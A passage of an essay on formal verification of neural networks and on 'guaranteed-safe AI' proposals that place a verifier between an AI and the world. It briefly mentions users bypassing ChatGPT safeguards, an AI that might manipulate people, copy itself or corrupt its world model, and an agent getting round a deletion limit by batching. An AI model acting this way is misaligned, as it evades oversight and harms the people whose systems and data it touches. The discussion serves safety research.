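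The racetrack task is a good argument for writing requirements down. Two cars learned from a route planner that avoided walls but did not account for other cars. With more of this data, networks trained without DSE learned to keep the cars away from walls but never from each other. The requirement that the cars stay apart added information that the data lacked, no matter how much of it was used.

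### Bounding a network's outputs

DSE requires computing the range of outputs that a network can produce. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) showed how to compute such ranges for much larger networks than earlier tools could handle. Chaudhuri worked on the project while at ETH Zurich. The underlying technique, abstract interpretation, runs a computation on a description of a whole set of inputs instead of on one input at a time.

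For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y), where x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Then 2x lies between 0 and 2, and −y lies between −1 and 0. Adding the lower bounds and the upper bounds puts 2x − y between −1 and 2. Taking the maximum with 0 raises the lower bound to 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2 for every possible pair of inputs.

The bounds are exact in this case, but they can be loose. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated numbers in that range and gives a result between −1 and 1. The same thing happens throughout a neural network, because many neurons depend on the same inputs, and the bounds can get looser from layer to layer. The true outputs always stay inside the computed range, so a successful proof is sound. But the range may be so wide that the analysis fails to prove something true.

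AI2 can reduce the slack by using shapes called zonotopes, which track shared sources of variation. A zonotope can represent x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, so x − x cancels to 0. Gehr and colleagues give an example in which 2x − y is never below −1. Intervals give a lower bound of −3 and a zonotope gives −2, so only the zonotope can prove that 2x − y never falls below −2. More precise shapes take longer to compute.

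One test of AI2 checked whether a network would still recognise a picture of a handwritten 8 after any brightening of its 84 brightest pixels. There are more than 10^1154 such pictures, and AI2 covered them all in a single pass. It proved such properties for networks with 53,000 neurons. The guarantee covers only variations on the chosen picture, not other handwritten 8s.

Verification has kept improving. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented a successor, DeepZ, which reached 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden units. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams tackled 25 sets of test problems in the field's yearly competition. Speed is still a research topic, as the title of *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation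 for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests.

All the networks whose sizes are given here are tiny compared with a language model with billions of parameters. Even a verifier fast enough for such a model would need a property to check. For a digit classifier, that property can be that the label stays the same, but there is no equally simple formula for an honest answer.

### Goals in temporal logic

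More recent work coauthored by Chaudhuri still uses formal requirements but no longer produces a readable program. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Shah, Voloshin and colleagues train neural policies to satisfy requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen over time. One task is to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region forever and never enter a blue one, while collecting small bonuses along the way.

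A learner that earns credit only for a full circuit may never complete one by chance, in which case it learns to collect the bonuses instead. The new method, CyclER, lists the sequences of steps that would satisfy the requirement and gives partial credit for progress along the best one. In the coloured-regions task, policies trained with CyclER completed two circuits per run on average. Policies trained with the main earlier method completed none, but collected more than twice as many bonuses.

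CyclER does not need a model of the surroundings, which makes it easier to use than REVEL, but its guarantee is much weaker. Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under their reward would satisfy the requirement with close to the highest achievable probability, but not that training finds that policy. They acknowledge that there may be no way to verify that it has.

### The challenge from large general models

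All these methods need an expert to supply a template, a safe starting program, a model of the physics or a safety property. Large language models are useful without any of this, and they have improved greatly since 2022. In the interview, the host described the view, which he associated with the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Geoffrey Hinton, that a large network can learn whatever symbolic reasoning it needs. Chaudhuri's own research has shifted too. The bibliography ML Anthology lists 17 entries for him from 2024 onwards, many of them on language models and theorem proving. Judging by their titles, only the temporal-logic paper is about training policies under a formal constraint.

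He replied that the general models are themselves becoming hybrids. An agent that writes code, runs it and reacts to the result is using a Python interpreter, which is a symbolic tool. AlphaProof, COPRA and AlphaProof Nexus all get feedback from Lean. He said neurosymbolic methods are now so common that the word is hardly necessary.

This is a fair description of how the best systems work, but it uses "neurosymbolic" in the loose sense he complained about. In PIRL, the program drives the car, so verifying the program verifies the driver. In an agent with a Python interpreter, a neural network decides what to run and how to use the result, so people would learn very little about the agent by verifying the interpreter.

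A language model could also write the controller, which would then do the driving. Chaudhuri described a similar method for science, in which a language model proposes formulas, varies the best ones and looks for patterns in them, and formulas are kept or discarded based on experimental data. For driving, this method could replace PIRL's slow search through templates and still produce code that a verifier can analyse. Someone would still have to provide the model of the road and the definition of danger.

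Chaudhuri considers abstraction an essential human ability that the language models of 2024 lacked, and he thought explicit modules were a good bet for making AI robust. But he acknowledged that a future language model, perhaps with a different training objective, might become robust without them. Progress since then makes this more plausible and weakens the argument that AI needs explicit structure to be capable.

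The argument for checking is stronger. If a neural network has driven a car a million miles without a crash, that record is the evidence for its safety. A proof would also cover roads the network has never driven, if the model of the car and the road is right. But people accept human drivers based on their records, so the effort of a proof is easiest to justify where even one failure would be unacceptable.

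## Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of specifying what people value

Some AI safety researchers think even one failure of a sufficiently advanced AI could be unacceptable, so they want proofs for such systems too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave several of these proposals a name and a common structure. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

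They think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would rather AI followed the example of civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

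### A gate between the AI and the world

Guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

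Suppose an AI balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The world model describes how power stations, cables and customers respond to each command. When the AI proposes commands, the verifier calculates an upper limit on the chance of a blackout and lets the commands through only if that limit is low enough. The AI can remain a black box, because nothing it proposes takes effect without the verifier's approval.

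Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computing time. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Ideally, collective deliberation should determine the acceptable level of risk.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

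| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited, easily stated properties | Tests with randomised details |
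| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking concepts to the physical world | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
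| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" treats level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs because, as in Chaudhuri's argument, people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

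### Proof as the only defence

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, makes the stronger claim that proof is the only guaranteed way to control a superintelligence. Both men also worked on the 2024 paper. They expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, to find and exploit weaknesses wherever a proof of safety is missing. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that against such an adversary "trying is not enough". They argue that proof would still work because even a superintelligence cannot do what is impossible.

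Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached, and that chips run only code with such a proof. They don't expect the deployed code to consist of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Other dangerous machines would also have checks, so if terrorists wanted to build and spread a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before they could be used.

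Only a proof can guarantee anything, but it guarantees only that the system meets a specification within a model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore verify the hardware too. That could stop known attacks of this kind, but an attacker could still exploit anything the physical model leaves out.

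### How Chaudhuri's work compares

Chaudhuri does not seem to have commented publicly on either proposal, so this comparison is based on the texts. He mostly wants to prove that a theorem is true or that a program meets its specification in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a low enough probability of harm, while Tegmark and Omohundro want harm to be physically impossible.

The proofs also cover different systems. Chaudhuri's imagined kernel is a finished piece of software, while guaranteed-safe AI applies the check to an AI that keeps acting. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the check to the chips, laboratories and drones the AI might use. The closest match in Chaudhuri's research is REVEL, which already has all three parts on a small scale.

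The threats differ as well. Chaudhuri is mainly concerned with bugs and the attackers who exploit them. Nora Ammann, another contributor to the 2024 paper, addresses a more dangerous threat in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers AI that could manipulate people, copy itself onto other computers or improve itself, but could not discover new physics by thought and simulation alone. Tegmark and Omohundro do not limit the AI's abilities in this way.

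How much of the world needs modelling depends on the task. The 2024 paper's examples include translating a program from C to Rust and a medical adviser. The world model for the translation consists of limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do, while the medical adviser's includes the human body. Chaudhuri's case and the case for guaranteed-safe AI are both strongest for tasks like program translation.

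Dalrymple and colleagues also consider an approach much like Chaudhuri's programmatic policies, in which people extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove properties of it directly. They suspect that this may be harder than building a world model, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The opposite may be true of driving, since PIRL's program for acceleration fits on a few lines, while a faithful model of the car and the track would not. But any proof that the car stays on the road would still need that model.

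### Precise and wrong

Specifications can be wrong even for software. The first sorting specification in the opening example was too loose, since an empty list passed. It is just as easy to write one that is too strict. Suppose a programmer requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but also requires each number to be less than the next, instead of less than or equal to it. The input 2, 2 then has no valid output, because 2 is not less than 2, so no program can meet the specification, however good the prover is.

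Every input to a sorting program should have exactly one right answer, so people can catch both mistakes by using a proof assistant to check whether a specification ensures this. The loose specification allows many answers for [3, 1], and the strict one allows none for [2, 2], so both fail. But a specification that asks for descending order passes, since it allows exactly one answer for every input. If the user wanted ascending order, that specification is wrong, and mathematics can't reveal the error.

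In their 2024 position paper, Chaudhuri and his coauthors call the design of specifications "particularly challenging". They suggest that AI could translate ordinary language or existing code into formal specifications, but warn that it is hard to tell whether a translation is faithful. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann is less worried. In *Prediction* (2025), he expects AI to make formal verification mainstream and the difficulty to shift to writing specifications. He counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

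Kleppmann is probably right about ordinary software, but a short definition can still be wrong. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that a design might pass a proof based on the wrong definition of safety. The commenter, who had experience in cryptography, wrote that errors in proofs and in definitions of security happen a lot in that field. Cryptographers are specialists working on narrow mathematical problems, so people defining safety for a hospital or a city can expect to make more mistakes.

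AI can help people find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it generate cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the two versions of the sorting rule, it would produce the input 2, 2, and someone who can't read Lean could still say what the answer should be. This works as long as one of the candidates is right or the case reminds someone of a requirement they had forgotten. CLEVER could grade AI-written specifications only because people had already written correct ones.

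Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding better tools of this kind. Ammann (2026), who directs the programme, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is therefore developing ways to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In an earlier reply to critics, Ammann sensibly warns against handing the world model over entirely to AI, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the standard used to judge it.

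### When the model is wrong

Proving claims about the physical world is also difficult. Ammann quotes a critic's example about Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

The grid shows how much this matters. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a blackout is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is one chance in a hundred that the model is wrong. A wrong model could, in the worst case, make a blackout certain. The best available guarantee is then:

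0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

That is about 1%. Lowering the proved risk to one in a billion would still leave it at about 1%. The real risk may be much lower, since a grid can survive many modelling errors, but the proof doesn't show this. In practice, the figure of one in a hundred would also come from testing, experience and judgement.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a system that acts repeatedly. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. They suggest running an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But ten verified runs of 100 steps add up to 1,000 steps, so repeating the verification helps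 only if someone has used the new data to check or improve the model.

Chaudhuri made much the same point about mathematics in the 2024 interview that Geometor transcribed. He imagined proofs with some "empirical" steps, which observation has to settle. Such a step might concern one place and time instead of a universal law. A mathematician could model it probabilistically but might choose the wrong probability distribution. He said formal reasoning built on that step would still provide some assurance, though a coarser model would leave more uncertainty. He compared this to natural science, where conclusions always depend on the modelling assumptions.

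This seems the right way to understand any proof about a physical system, and it fits poorly with the word "guaranteed". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that adding a world model hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers worked directly on identifying the dangers that worry them and explaining why those dangers would or would not arise.

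Agustín Martinez Suñé, who works on guaranteed-safe methods for AI agents, replied to one critic that the approach does not require a 0% failure rate. That is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe harm as impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions open to criticism.

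Ammann's most substantial answer is that a model need not be exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can therefore allow for every outcome they cannot rule out and prove safety for all of them. However, allowing for more outcomes can make the system less useful. If the model of a road lets other drivers do anything, no journey is provably safe and the car can never be driven.

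DNA synthesis is a good test of this answer, because Tegmark and Omohundro wanted design software to produce only what is provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes the smaller task of modeling whether any protein in a given virus could get the virus into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus cannot infect people. This test would reject some useful gene therapies and might pass a sequence that codes for a toxin. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list would be easier still to build. The proof would then have to cover only the machine's controls, and biologists would have to judge the effects on humans when they drew up the list.

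A monitor can also compare the world model's predictions with what actually happens and switch to a simpler backup controller when they diverge, much as REVEL falls back on its shield. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead to confirm that the backup could still take over safely. This suits a grid or an aircraft, where instruments can detect trouble, but it is much less useful when the first sign of an error is the harm itself.

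### Harm, fairness and consent

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases even when they know all the facts. Replacing harm with something measurable is risky because a powerful AI may find ways to improve the measurement without reducing the harm. A hospital AI that uses complaints as its measure of harm could lower the count by making complaints harder to file.

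Fairness is difficult in another way, because it has several precise definitions that conflict. Suppose that 100 people from each of two towns apply for loans, and that 60 from the first town and 30 from the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight could approve exactly those 90 people, but the approval rates would be 60% and 30%. To make the rates equal, the lender must turn away people who would repay or lend to people who would not. A proof assistant can confirm this conflict, but choosing between equal approval rates and lending to exactly the people who would repay is not a mathematical problem.

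Consent depends on facts that are rarely available to a computer. Engineers could prove that a hospital's software never releases a patient's records without a signed form, but a signature doesn't prove that the patient understood the form or felt free to refuse.

One reply is to specify only narrow prohibitions. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties such as keeping out anyone without valid credentials, long before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts cannot be defined. For example, a car can have a rule to keep a minimum distance from every object, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

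This reply works well for the cases it covers, but Ammann acknowledges that chatbots are not among them. She considers formal safety specifications for chatbots intractable because natural language is too open a domain. This is a large exception, since talking to people is one of the main things AI does. She also says that guaranteed-safe AI is a way to contain an advanced AI while still getting useful work out of it, not a way to give it the right goals.

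Another reply is to admit uncertainty about the specification. A verifier could use several definitions of harm and block anything that counts as harmful under any of them, but with enough definitions it would block nearly everything. Weighting the definitions would let more through, but someone would have to choose the weights, which is again a judgement about values. AI could also try to learn what people value from their behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even unlimited data usually fits more than one account of a person's values. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may like exercise or be afraid of lifts.

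The remaining option is to let people decide on values and prove only what they manage to state. Outsiders can read an explicit specification and object to it, which is much harder with preferences encoded in a neural network. The ARIA programme includes research on how groups affected by a system could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on formal bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Chaudhuri's work fits this option best, since in his examples people decide what the software should do and machines do the rest. He has said little in public about human values, and his thought experiment about the kernel doesn't cover what to do when the people writing the specification disagree.

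### Rules for AI agents

Narrow prohibitions are now being used to limit AI agents, which take actions through other software. In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer argued for formally verifying agents' workflows. In a 2026 talk, *Return of the Theorem*, he proposed treating agents as guilty until proven innocent, so that no action goes ahead until a formal check has shown it to be safe. He would write the rules in logic and use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If "the agent carries out this plan" and "customer data leaves the company" cannot both be true, the plan passes that rule. The check examines only the plan, so its result doesn't change with the agent's intentions or with any malicious instruction hidden in a web page the agent has read.

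Such a rule could have saved the customer records in the earlier example, where an agent had the administrator's password. Suppose the company forbids deleting more than 100 records at once without a person's approval. The agent can no longer delete all 40,000 together, but it can delete them in 400 batches of 100. A daily limit would close that gap, but the agent could still overwrite the records with blanks, so although each gap is easy to close, somebody has to think of it first.

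Companies and funders are already trying checks of this kind. Amazon Web Services has introduced automated reasoning checks for AI agents, which Fisher and Cook discussed on The Cognitive Revolution. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists SafePlanBench, in which Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi-Xuan evaluate a guaranteed-safe approach for language-model agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects on whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents. The figures to look for are how many harmful actions such rules stop and how much useful work they block.

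ARIA's programme began in 2024 with the larger goal of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, which is close to what Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama recommended in 2023.
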